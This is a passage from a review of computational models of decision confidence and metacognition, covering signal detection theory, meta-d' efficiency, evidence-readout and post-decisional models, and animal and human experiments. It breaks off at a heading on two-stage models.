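# Confidence as a readout of the decision or as a separate inference about it: computational models and what they imply for machine self-assessment

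## Choices, evidence and confidence: the basic terms

In research on decision-making, confidence is an estimate of how likely one's own choice is to be right. Psychologists have asked people for such estimates since the early years of the field. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) quote an early conclusion that confidence and accuracy are generally correlated, but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". Later work has mostly agreed. Metacognition is the wider capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own mental operations. Animals cannot fill in a rating scale, so experimenters infer their confidence from behaviour, such as how long a rat will wait for a reward it may not have earned. Language models will give a percentage when asked how confident they are.

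Theories differ on where confidence comes from. Some treat it as a readout of the same internal evidence that settled the choice, so strong evidence produces both a choice and high confidence in it. Others propose a further process that estimates how likely the choice was to be right, much as one person might judge another person's choice. Several models fall between these views. Most of the terms for telling the models apart come from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, and one simple experiment is enough to introduce them.

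A woman looks at a screen of moving dots. Most jitter at random, but some drift together, either left or right. She presses a key for the direction she thinks she saw, then gives a percentage for how sure she is that her choice is correct. She does this a few hundred times without feedback. Researchers call the left-or-right judgement the type 1 task and the confidence rating the type 2 task.

### Noisy evidence, the criterion and d'

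Signal detection theory began as a way of evaluating radar systems, and psychologists adapted it in the early 1950s (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence and metacognition*). The theory assumes that each display produces an internal response in the viewer, which it represents as a single number, x. Larger values of x favour "right" and smaller ones favour "left". A single number simplifies what a visual system does with a cloud of dots, but it is still useful.

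The number x varies from trial to trial, even when the display stays the same, because nervous systems are noisy. Over many trials, its values form two bell curves (normal distributions), one for rightward displays and one with a lower mean for leftward displays. The curves overlap, which causes mistakes because a rightward display occasionally produces an x that looks leftward.

The viewer chooses a key by comparing x with a threshold, the criterion c. She presses "right" if x exceeds c and "left" otherwise. Because x determines which key she presses, it is the decision variable. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, write it as X_act, a symbol that will recur.

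How well she can do depends on how far apart the two curves lie compared with how wide they are. The standard measure is d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = (mean of x on rightward trials − mean of x on leftward trials) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation that the two curves share. By convention x = 0 marks the point where the curves cross, and σ = 1, so the means lie at +d'/2 and −d'/2.

With d' = 2 and a criterion at 0, she presses "right" on 84% of rightward trials (the hit rate) and wrongly presses "right" on 16% of leftward trials (the false alarm rate). If the experimenter starts to penalise wrong "right" responses more heavily than wrong "left" ones, and she moves her criterion up to 0.5, her hit rate falls to 69% and her false alarm rate to about 7%. She can still tell the two directions apart as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to press "right".

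An experimenter never observes x, only key presses, but the presses are enough to recover both quantities:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first formula gives 1 − (−1) = 2 with the criterion at 0, and 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 with the criterion at 0.5. So d' measures the ability to tell left from right separately from the preference for one answer, which c measures. This holds only if the curves are normal and equally wide. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, note that the theory's predictions match observed hit and false alarm rates well across a range of tasks.

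### Confidence in a choice and certainty about the dots

The confidence variable, X_conf, is the internal quantity on which the viewer bases her rating. Whether it is the same thing as X_act is left open for now. Fleming and Daw define confidence as the probability that the choice matches the true state of the world:

confidence = P(choice = true direction, given the internal evidence and the choice made)

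Everyday speech doesn't separate confidence from certainty about the dots. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, reserves "confidence" for belief in the success of one's own decisions, actions or propositions, and uses "certainty" for degrees of belief about other things. The viewer can be more or less certain about which way the dots drift, or how fast, without having chosen anything. Confidence is always about a particular choice, whether she has already made it or is only considering it.

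In a two-way task, certainty about the stimulus and confidence in the response often have the same value, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose d' = 2, the two directions are equally common, and x is 1 on some trial. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rightward drift is then 0.88. If she presses "right", her confidence should also be 0.88. But if her finger slips and she presses "left", her certainty about the dots is unchanged, while her confidence in her response should be 0.12. The plain theory above doesn't allow for such slips, because the criterion alone determines the response, but people make them all the time and often notice them. With more than two options, certainty and confidence differ even without a slip. If the dots could drift in any of four directions, a full description of her certainty would take four probabilities, but her confidence in the direction she picked would still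 be one number.

### Calibration, bias and sensitivity

The formula above describes what a rating should be. Actual ratings can go wrong in two separate ways. For example, suppose three people each do 200 trials of the dots task, and each gets 150 right and 50 wrong. Each uses only two ratings, a higher one and a lower one.

| Person | Ratings used | Correct trials given the higher rating (of 150) | Wrong trials given the higher rating (of 50) | Average rating | Actually correct |
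|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% or 60% | 90 | 10 | 75% | 75% |
| Ben | 90% or 60% | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| Carla | 99% or 85% | 90 | 10 | 92% | 75% |

Calibration is the match between the ratings and the actual rate of success. Ana's is perfect. She said "90%" on 100 trials and got 90 of them right, and she said "60%" on the other 100 and got 60 right. Ben's average rating matches his overall accuracy, but he was right 75% of the time whether he said "90%" or "60%". Carla is overconfident by 17 points on average. This tendency to rate high (or low) regardless of underlying performance is called metacognitive bias.

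Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's ratings separate their correct choices from their errors. Ana and Carla have the same sensitivity because each gave the higher rating to 60% of her correct trials (the type 2 hit rate) and to 20% of her errors (the type 2 false alarm rate). Ben gave his higher rating to half of his correct trials and half of his errors, so his ratings carry no information about which choices were wrong.

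Fleming and Lau describe two scores from the literature on probability judgement that quantify the difference. The calibration score is the squared gap between each rating and the share of trials correct at that rating, averaged over all trials, so lower is better. The resolution score measures how widely the success rates at the different ratings spread around the overall success rate, so higher is better. Ana scores 0 on calibration and 0.0225 on resolution, Ben scores 0.0225 and 0, and Carla scores about 0.035 and 0.0225.

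Sensitivity matters a good deal more than calibration for the question of where confidence comes from. Carla could quickly repair her calibration by learning to write "90%" where she used to write "99%" and "60%" where she used to write "85%", but she would know no more about which of her answers were mistakes. Relabelling of this kind cannot help Ben. Calibration also varies with task difficulty. Miyoshi and colleagues point to the hard-easy effect, the tendency of people to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

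### Meta-d' and its ratio to d'

Sensitivity depends on how hard the task is. In the extreme case, which Fleming and Lau describe, someone who guesses at random gets half the trials right, but introspection could not pick out the right answers because they are flukes. Comparing raw sensitivity between an easy task and a hard one therefore reveals little about self-knowledge. A better measure is sensitivity relative to what the person's performance makes possible, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency.

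If confidence is a readout of x, signal detection theory provides a benchmark for it. The natural rule is that confidence grows with the distance of x from the criterion c. In the simplest version, the viewer sets two extra thresholds, one on each side of c, and reports high confidence whenever x falls outside them. Maniscalco and Lau work through the case of d' = 2, with c at 0 and confidence thresholds at −1 and +1. On rightward trials, x exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 and exceeds 1 with probability 0.50, so the share of correct "right" responses given with high confidence is 0.50/0.84, or 0.59. On leftward trials, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.023, so the share of incorrect "right" responses given with high confidence is 0.14. By symmetry, "left" responses give the same figures. If the task gets harder and d' drops to 1, the same thresholds yield 0.45 and 0.22. The two shares are closer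 together because the evidence is weaker, not because the viewer's introspection is worse.

Moving the confidence thresholds in or out changes both rates together and traces a curve. Maniscalco and Lau's central observation is that d' and c determine this curve for each of the two responses. The viewer's thresholds determine only her position on it.

That makes it possible to run the calculation backwards. The analyst first estimates d' and c from the key presses alone. Next comes the same model fitted to the ratings alone, with the analyst searching for the value of d' that would make a perfect readout produce the observed pattern of high and low confidence on correct and wrong trials. Maniscalco and Lau, who introduced the method in 2012, call this second value meta-d'. Since both numbers are in the same units, one can be divided by the other:

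metacognitive efficiency = meta-d' / d'

A pure readout should give a ratio of 1. The choice and the rating use the same x, with nothing lost or added before the rating, so the ratings and the choices must imply the same d'. If noise enters between the choice and the rating, the ratio falls. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence available for the decision.

Ana's ratio is above 1. A person who is right 75% of the time with no preference for either key has a d' of about 1.35. If that person's ratings were a perfect readout and 60% of their correct trials got high ratings, about 28% of their errors would too, or 14 out of 50. Ana gave high ratings to only 10. Her meta-d' is about 1.7 and her ratio nearly 1.3, as if her ratings drew on information she had not used in her choices. A difference of four trials in fifty could easily be luck, and with real data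 one would want many more trials before drawing a conclusion. Ben's ratio is 0, and Carla's is the same as Ana's, because the ratio ignores the labels people put on their ratings.

Ratios above 1 occur in real experiments. Fleming and Daw say they see them routinely, and they disagree with Maniscalco and Lau's suggestion that such values may be artefacts of estimation error or of criteria that vary from trial to trial. The disagreement matters because a simple readout cannot have a true ratio above 1.

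The ratio has limits as a test. A low value can have more than one cause, since Fleming and Lau point out that confidence thresholds that shift between trials lower it just as extra noise in the evidence does. The ratio is also unstable when d' is close to zero. Another problem arises in tasks that ask whether a signal was present, rather than which way it moved, because the two curves may differ in width. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers with unequal curves and found that a model with equal curves but different metacognitive ability for "yes" and "no" responses could fit the data well, and the reverse also held. Fleming reports that other researchers have challenged the claim that the ratio is fully independent of bias and task performance. Miyoshi and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison by Rahnev in which no existing measure had every desirable property, but they still regard meta-d'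 as a reasonable choice for now, which seems fair. Finally, a pure readout predicts a ratio of 1, but a separate process with evidence of about the right quality could produce the same value.

### The question

A confidence rating does not by itself show whether X_act and X_conf are the same variable. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, observe that a rating is second-order behaviour because it is about an earlier response, but that the person might produce it from information about the stimulus alone, without representing the decision. In a first-order model the two variables are identical, and the viewer's confidence is the strength of the evidence that drove her key press. In a post-decisional model X_conf equals X_act plus any evidence she processed after the key press, so she can change her mind. In a second-order model X_conf is a distinct variable that is only correlated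 with X_act. The viewer cannot inspect what drove her choice, so she has to infer it from X_conf, the key she finds she has pressed, and her beliefs about her own reliability.

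## Confidence read directly off the evidence for the choice

In the first-order model, the viewer's rating depends only on how far x, the number that determines her key press, lies from the criterion. The rating can depend on this distance in almost any way, as long as a greater distance never lowers the rating. The viewer could report the distance on some private scale or convert it into the probability that she is right.

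### Turning distance into a probability

Fleming and Daw place the mean of x at +1 for rightward displays and at −1 for leftward ones, and give both curves the standard deviation σ. The criterion is 0, and the two directions are equally common. With σ = 1, this is the d' = 2 case from the dots task. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of rightward drift equal the height of the rightward curve at x divided by the height of the leftward curve at x:

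P(right | x) / P(left | x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) = exp(2x/σ²)

Everything except the 2x/σ² cancels when the squares are multiplied out. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the probability of rightward drift is 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²)). When x is negative she presses "left", and the same formula with the sign flipped gives the probability of leftward drift. One line covers both cases:

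confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²))

With σ = 1, an x of 0.8 gives a confidence of about 0.83, and an x of 0.05 gives about 0.52. If the viewer's nervous system were noisier, with σ = 2, the same x of 0.8 would justify a confidence of only 0.60. To use the formula, she therefore needs a fairly good idea of her own σ, and she cannot get that from a single value of x. Researchers who favour readout models disagree mainly about whether people have this knowledge and use it.

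### The floor on confidence

A viewer who follows this rule can never believe that she has probably made a mistake, because she always chooses the likelier direction, which has a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose the dots drift left but noise produces an x of +0.05. She wrongly presses "right", with confidence 0.52. As Fleming and Daw point out, any evidence against the choice would have changed the choice too, so the simplest first-order model rules out error detection.

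Someone who picks the likeliest of n options has a confidence of at least 1/n, so the minimum falls as options are added. Her confidence is also never less than the probability of the best alternative. If the dots could drift in four directions and the evidence gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, her confidence is 0.4. She thinks she is more likely wrong than right, but she hasn't detected an error, because every other answer was less likely to be right. Fleming and Daw therefore define error detection by comparison with an alternative, and confidence below 0.5 is a sign of it only when there are two options.

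The floor also assumes that she is trying to be right as often as possible. In the earlier example, penalties for wrong "right" responses led her to move the criterion up to 0.5, so she presses "left" when x is 0.3 even though the probability of rightward drift is 0.65. Her confidence in "left" should then be 0.35, and she already knew this when she pressed the key. An experimenter who wants to use ratings below 50% as evidence against the first-order model therefore has to reward both responses equally.

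### The X-pattern

Confidence ratings often rise with stimulus strength on correct trials and fall with it on errors. Plotted against stimulus strength, the two lines start together at zero and move apart, forming a sideways V that researchers call an X-pattern. This looks like self-monitoring, as if viewers notice their mistakes, and notice them more clearly when the stimulus is strong.

The first-order model produces the same pattern without separately monitoring the decision. If x has mean +s on rightward trials and −s on leftward trials, where s is the motion strength, and σ stays at 1, the average distance of x from the criterion is as follows.

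| Strength s | Share correct | Average distance, correct trials | Average distance, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error occurs when noise pushes x to the wrong side of the criterion. When the stimulus is strong, this rarely happens, and when it does, x usually ends up only just across. Errors on easy trials therefore come with weak internal evidence, and so with low confidence. In Fleming and Daw's account, the pattern arises because the experimenter can plot ratings only against s, which the viewer doesn't know, and not against x. Plotting them against the distance of x from the criterion would give a single rising line for correct and wrong trials.

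This result depends on the viewer not knowing s. If she knew s on every trial and used it, the formula would become 1/(1 + exp(−2s|x|/σ²)). At the average error distances in the table, confidence would then be 0.65, 0.74 and 0.82 for strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, so confidence on errors would rise with strength. We should therefore expect an X-pattern from a viewer who applies the same rule to easy and hard trials. An X-pattern doesn't show that confidence is a readout, though, because Fleming and Daw found that their post-decisional and second-order models also reproduce it.

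### Rats that give up and monkeys that take the sure bet

If confidence is this simple, animals without language should have it. Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues tested this in rats in a 2008 *Nature* paper. According to Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008), the rats smelled mixtures of two chemicals and earned a small reward for indicating which component was stronger. The decision was harder when the mixture was closer to even. The team recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that both rats and humans have. After the rat had chosen but before it learned the outcome, neurons there fired much more on hard decisions than on easy ones.

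The researchers then made the rats wait much longer for the reward and let them abandon the wait to start a new trial, so a rat had good reason to stay only if it was sure of its answer. The rats abandoned uncertain trials more often. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010), which describes the experiment, reports that the rats were also more likely to give up after a wrong choice. The first-order model predicts this too, because errors tend to happen when the evidence is close to the boundary.

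Kepecs concluded that estimating confidence in a choice is no more complex for the brain than calculating the choice itself. The results are compatible with that, but they don't establish that the two calculations share a variable. The orbitofrontal signal could be a readout of the evidence or the output of a separate process of similar quality. The signal also seems fairly general, based on later work. *Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* reports that single neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex encode confidence whether the animal is judging smells or sounds.

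Linking confidence to the decision variable itself requires recordings from neurons that take part in the decision. *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) reports recordings from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of two rhesus monkeys. Neurons in this part of the parietal cortex fire when a monkey plans an eye movement to a particular spot. When a monkey reports the direction of moving dots with its eyes, the firing rate of these neurons rises as evidence for their target accumulates. This firing rate is one of the better candidates for a decision variable that anyone has recorded.

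The monkeys watched dots for between 100 and 900 milliseconds, waited for more than a second, and then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A correct answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out and no drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait, at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at this target always earned a drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. Because the monkeys did not know during the motion whether the third target would appear, they had to judge the direction on every trial. The two animals completed 150,558 trials.

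The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. An animal could do that by recognising hard displays, without any sense of how well its own decision had gone. Kiani and Shadlen therefore compared accuracy on trials where a monkey declined the sure bet with accuracy on trials that did not offer it. The monkeys were more accurate when they had declined it, at almost every combination of motion strength and duration. The advantage also held for trials that repeated exactly the same dots, so the difference had to come from inside the animal.

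The neural data fit this account. For 70 neurons, the experimenters placed one direction target at the spot to which the neuron responded. High firing before the sure bet appeared went with choosing that target, low firing with choosing the opposite one, and intermediate firing with taking the sure bet. The firing varied too little from trial to trial for the intermediate average to be a mixture of high and low trials. When a neuron's typical response to each motion strength and direction was subtracted, the remaining fluctuations still predicted the sure bet. The 19 neurons that responded to the location of the sure target carried no useful information until that target appeared, which is evidence against the monkeys simply paying attention to that location.

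### Why elapsed time matters

In Kiani and Shadlen's account, confidence depends on elapsed time as well as firing rate. They modelled the decision as a running total v that starts at zero and drifts up or down as evidence arrives. The decision ends when v reaches an upper or lower bound, or when the dots disappear, and the sign of v determines the choice. The same v can warrant different levels of confidence depending on how long it took to reach, because the monkey does not know how strong the motion is.

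For example, suppose half the trials have strong motion, which moves the total by an average of 2 per second, and half have weak motion, which moves it by an average of 0.5 per second, while noise adds a variance of 1 per second. A total of +1 would mean a 98% chance that rightward is correct if all trials were strong, and a 73% chance if all were weak. With a mixture, the monkey has to average over the two possibilities, and the weights depend on how much time has passed. After half a second, a total of +1 could easily come from strong motion, and the probability that rightward is correct is 87%. After two seconds, strong motion would normally have driven the total much higher, so the motion was probably weak, and the probability is 75%.

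In the model, the monkey takes the sure bet when the probability of being correct, given the accumulated evidence v and the elapsed time, falls below a fixed level. Kiani and Shadlen fitted three free parameters to how often the monkeys took the sure bet and to their accuracy on trials that did not offer it. The fitted model predicted accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the bet, data the researchers had not used in the fit, and explained 95% of the variance.

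Adding elapsed time complicates the readout without undermining it. Time affects how far confidence rises above 0.5 but never reverses which direction is likelier, so confidence in the choice still cannot fall below 0.5. Kiani and Shadlen wrote that their mechanism "removes the need to resort to metacognitive explanations". For this task that seems right. However, the task could not have revealed error detection, because the monkeys could take the sure bet only instead of choosing a direction, not after choosing one. The recordings are also correlational, so they show that LIP activity carries the relevant information, not that the monkey's wager depends on it.

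### The balance of evidence

In 1979 the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed a way to get graded confidence, without relying on decision time, from a process that stops at a fixed bound. His model has two accumulators, one collecting evidence for "left" and the other for "right", and the first to reach a threshold decides the choice. The winner's total is therefore the same on every trial, so only the loser's total shows how close the decision was. In his account, confidence reflects the difference between the two totals at the moment of decision, which he called the balance of evidence.

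Suppose evidence arrives in separate pieces, each of which favours the true direction with probability 0.6, and the first direction to reach the threshold of 10 pieces wins. If "right" wins by 10 to 2, the odds that it is correct are 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to the power of 8, or about 26 to 1, so confidence is 0.96. If it wins by 10 to 9, the odds are only 1.5 to 1 and confidence is 0.60. The winner always has more evidence than the loser, so confidence cannot fall below 0.5 here either. This is a first-order model with a slightly richer source of evidence.

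Recent work still uses this idea. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, start from a race between accumulators and look for confidence in populations of LIP neurons while monkeys judge moving dots at their own pace. Shortly before the monkey reported its choice, neurons tied to the chosen side carried information about whether the choice was correct. They showed that this information would give rise to the behavioural signatures of confidence seen in people. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reports that a neural network trained on a perceptual task came to represent its decisions and its confidence with one common decision variable, and compares this to the findings in LIP.

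### Probability or raw evidence

Researchers who favour a readout agree that confidence is a function of the internal evidence, but they disagree about which function. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people report the probability that their choice is correct, as in the formula above. The main rival hypothesis is that people set their confidence thresholds directly on the raw evidence and never compute a probability.

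Confidence based on distance from the criterion is hard to tell apart from confidence based on the probability of being right. Suppose a viewer says "sure" whenever x is more than 0.8 from the criterion. With σ = 1, she behaves exactly like someone who says "sure" whenever the probability of being right exceeds 0.83. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) make the general point that when the evidence is a single number, any steadily rising function of it can produce the same ratings, provided the thresholds move to match. To distinguish the two accounts, an experiment has to give the viewer evidence that consists of more than one number per trial.

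Aitchison and colleagues compared three rules for turning a pair of signals into confidence. Their 26 participants saw two brief displays, one after the other, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and participants had to say which display contained it. Each display yields its own signal. The Difference rule, a static version of the balance of evidence, subtracts one signal from the other. The Max rule uses only the signal from the chosen display. The Bayesian rule computes the probability that the choice is right, averaging over the four contrast levels used in the experiment.

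The rules give different results for particular trials. The table uses the noise level from Aitchison and colleagues' illustration of their models (σ = 0.07), and its signals are in units of added contrast.

| Signal from chosen display | Signal from other display | Difference rule | Max rule | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
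| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

Someone who uses the Difference rule should be equally confident in the top two cases, and someone who uses the Max rule should be equally confident in the top and bottom cases. A Bayesian's confidence would differ across all three.

The Difference rule did worst in both versions of the experiment. Eleven participants chose a display first and rated their confidence afterwards, and the Bayesian rule best described most of them. The other 15 gave their choice and confidence in a single response, and the Bayesian and Max rules were about equally common among them. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that the combined response was more demanding and led some participants to use a shortcut. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the study compared the Bayesian rule with only two others.

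The Max rule is worth examining even though it lost. It ignores evidence against the choice, so if both signals get stronger by the same amount, confidence rises while the gap between them, which drives the choice, stays the same. It also produces confident errors. When the target display gives a strong signal, a wrong choice requires an even stronger signal from the other display, which the Max rule turns into high confidence. Strictly speaking, X_conf no longer equals X_act under this rule, because the choice uses the difference between the signals and the rating uses only one of them. But the rule adds no new evidence, and since the chosen signal is always the larger one, the viewer still can't detect an error. Using such a rule need not reflect a failure to reason properly. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco,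 Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) attributes confidence that looks suboptimal to the wiring of the circuits that make the decision.

Later comparisons have mostly gone against the Bayesian hypothesis. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, used two categorisation tasks in which a Bayesian has to adjust for the reliability of the evidence in a specific way. Participants adjusted for it, which a pure raw-evidence rule would not predict, but simple heuristics described the adjustment better than the Bayesian calculation did. *Modality independent or modality specific* found much the same in vision and hearing. Models that scale the strength of the evidence beat the Bayesian ones for every participant, even when the Bayesian models could include extra noise or mistaken beliefs about the task. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks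 of Bayesian structural inference* provides some evidence for the Bayesian hypothesis. People judged which of four structures a moving display had, and their confidence rose with the probability that a Bayesian model assigned to their answer. I give this less weight than a direct comparison between models, because a heuristic that roughly tracks that probability could produce a similar curve.

The most direct test comes from Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*. It compares easy and hard conditions, so it needs only one number per trial. Suppose a viewer gives a high rating whenever the evidence x exceeds 1. The odds that she is right at that threshold are about 1.6 to 1 when d' is 0.5, 2.7 to 1 when d' is 1, and 7.4 to 1 when d' is 2. To keep the odds at 2.7 to 1 in every condition, she has to move the threshold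 to 2 in the hard condition and to 0.5 in the easy one. A Bayesian who knows the difficulty therefore shifts her thresholds along x to keep the odds constant, while someone who uses raw evidence keeps the thresholds fixed and lets the odds vary.

Xue and colleagues ran this test in three experiments with 20 people each. Participants judged whether a noisy striped patch tilted left or right at three levels of contrast. For each threshold, they calculated a change score between the hard and easy conditions, which is 0 if the threshold stays the same.

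| Experiment | What participants knew about difficulty | Change along x | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explicit information | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2 | A cue before each trial, and practice with feedback | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Same difficulty for 120 trials in a row, with feedback | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The thresholds stayed much closer to fixed positions on x than to fixed odds. Experiment 1 is weak evidence by itself, because a Bayesian who can't tell easy trials from hard ones would also keep her thresholds fixed on x. The other two experiments mostly remove this ambiguity. Xue and colleagues also fitted eight pairs of models that differed only in the confidence rule, and the raw-evidence model outperformed its Bayesian counterpart in every pair in all three experiments.

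The advantage shrank with practice. In the first half of Experiment 3, the change scores were 0.24 along x and 0.77 in log odds. In the second half they were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.52. Xue and colleagues still interpret the second half as closer to the raw-evidence pattern, but participants completed only 720 trials, and it isn't clear how they would have responded after several thousand. People may begin with fixed thresholds and slowly learn to correct them.

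Neither result is evidence about whether X_conf and X_act are the same variable, because a viewer who computes a probability from x and one who puts thresholds on x both read their confidence off the evidence that drove the choice. The experiments could not have shown a violation of the floor, because the rating scale ran from 50 to 100.

The distinction carries over to machines. For a deep neural network, Xue and colleagues would count the last layer's output as raw evidence, but not likelihoods or log odds computed from it. By that standard, the log-probability of a language model's answer, the most obvious candidate for a confidence readout, counts as a probability rather than raw evidence.

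## Confidence from later evidence or a noisy copy

People often know at once that they have pressed the wrong key. A pure readout cannot explain this because its confidence can't fall below a floor. The obvious fix is to let X_conf differ from X_act. The viewer might keep taking in evidence after she chooses, or rate her choice from a noisy copy of the evidence behind it. In either case she is still judging the dots and doesn't have to infer anything about herself as a decision-maker.

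### A second sample

In Fleming and Daw's post-decisional model, the viewer chooses exactly as before, by the sign of X_act. She then receives a second sample of evidence, X_new, which has the same mean and the same noise as the first, and adds the two together:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

With the means of each sample at +1 and −1, the sum has a mean of +2 on rightward trials and −2 on leftward ones, and its variance is 2σ². Bayes' rule then gives

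P(right | X_conf) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_conf/σ²))

This is the readout formula with the sum in place of the single sample, because each sample contributes 2x/σ² to the log odds and independent pieces of evidence add up. Her confidence is this probability if she pressed "right" and one minus it if she pressed "left". The readout formula used |x| because the choice always agreed with the sign of x. The sum can disagree with the choice, so this formula drops the absolute value, and confidence can fall below 0.5.

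Suppose σ = 1 and the first sample is +0.4. The probability of rightward drift is then 0.69, and she presses "right". The second sample is −1.4, which by itself would put that probability at 0.06. The two samples sum to −1.0, so her confidence in "right" falls to 0.12. She now gives "left" a probability of 0.88, so she has detected an error without feedback.

With these settings, 16% of her choices are wrong. The second sample takes her confidence below 0.5 on about two thirds of those errors and about 3% of her correct choices. If she gives a high rating whenever X_conf favours her choice by more than 1, she gives it to 84% of her correct choices and 9% of her errors. The perfect readout with a threshold of 1 gives it to 59% and 14%. Her meta-d'/d' ratio is about 1.8. Assuming a second sample as good as the first is generous, but even a poor one raises the ratio above 1. Late evidence is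 therefore a natural explanation for the high ratios that Fleming and Daw report.

### Accumulating to a bound

The two-sample model does not specify when the viewer decides. The standard model that does is the drift diffusion model, which Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* as an excellent account of both choices and response times. It has the same form as Kiani and Shadlen's running total. The total moves at an average speed δ, the drift rate, and the viewer chooses "right" when it reaches +θ and "left" when it reaches −θ. If the strength of the evidence is known, stopping at a fixed total is the best possible rule.

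If the noise adds a variance of s² per second, a total of v makes the log odds in favour of "right" 2δv/s². At the moment of decision v is always θ or −θ, so with δ, s and θ all equal to 1 the observer's confidence is 0.88 on every trial. Real ratings vary a great deal, even when the difficulty stays the same. Elapsed time provides some variation, as does the losing option's total in Vickers's race model. Post-decisional models keep the single total and let it continue to accumulate evidence after the choice.

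### Changes of mind

The best-known evidence that the total keeps accumulating after a decision comes from hand movements. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, had three people judge the direction of moving dots and report it by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. Each person did at least 500 training trials and then 1,500 test trials. On some trials the hand started towards one target and then curved to the other. Most of these reversals corrected an error, and they improved accuracy for all three people.

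Participants could change their minds after they started to move, without seeing anything new, because what they see takes time to affect the choice. Recordings from monkeys suggest that motion on the screen takes about 200 milliseconds to start influencing the accumulation of evidence, and that another 80 or so pass between the decision and the movement. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the total delay at 300 to 400 milliseconds in their participants. When the hand starts to move, about the last third of a second of dots has reached the eye but hasn't yet affected the choice.

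The researchers tested this by measuring the chance moment-to-moment fluctuations in the dots' motion on each trial and checking which ones agreed with the choice. Fluctuations early in the display supported the initial choice, and those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little bearing on it. On trials with a change of mind, the early support was weaker and the late fluctuations favoured the final choice. *Metacognition in human decision-making* points out that the decisive motion was on the screen before the hand moved, but the switch came only afterwards. This pattern would not appear if people had merely reconsidered old evidence or corrected a slip of the hand.

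Their model adds two parameters to the diffusion process. After the total reaches a bound and settles the initial choice, it keeps moving as the delayed evidence comes in. If it reaches a second bound, the change-of-mind bound, the viewer reverses her choice. If a deadline arrives first, she keeps her initial choice. In the fits for all three people, the second bound lay on the opposite side of zero from the first. In terms of confidence, they reversed only when the evidence favored the other choice by some margin.

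A simpler rule would be to wait for all the delayed evidence and then choose the likelier direction. This maximises final accuracy, but it predicts more changes than people made and has them all happen at the end, whereas some hands turned early. Resulaj and colleagues suggest that people also consider the effort of turning late. Their model explains why corrections were most common at intermediate motion strengths. After an error, the evidence total has to move from one bound to the other side of zero within a fraction of a second, which takes strong motion, but very strong motion rarely produces an error. The model captured 63% to 85% of the variance in changes to the correct answer and 76% to 99% in changes to the wrong one. The sample was small, although each person contributed many trials.

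Later experiments found similar behaviour in other conditions. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* puts the delay at about 400 milliseconds and again finds that the evidence within it corrects errors more often than it spoils correct choices. In *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, participants viewed fluctuating brightness on a screen and changed their minds on 24% of trials. They corrected errors on 18.5% of all trials and spoiled correct answers on 5.4%, which raised their accuracy from 67% to 80%. Over about a second, the evidence shifted from favouring the initial choice to favouring the final one. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients moved a mouse to a target without time pressure while the stimulus stayed on the screen. They changed course on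 about 10% of trials, and a model with continued accumulation could predict when they did so.

Late evidence doesn't explain every change of mind. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, observed changes of mind in a motion task with no new evidence after the initial decision. Most occurred on trials with slow initial responses, which suggests a different mechanism, since a person who responds slowly should have little unused evidence left. Resulaj and colleagues exclude some cases from their account, such as a person who briefly confuses which response goes with which direction, or one who remembers something relevant. Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, concludes that two competing theories of why people reverse a decision may both be correct.

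### The two-stage model

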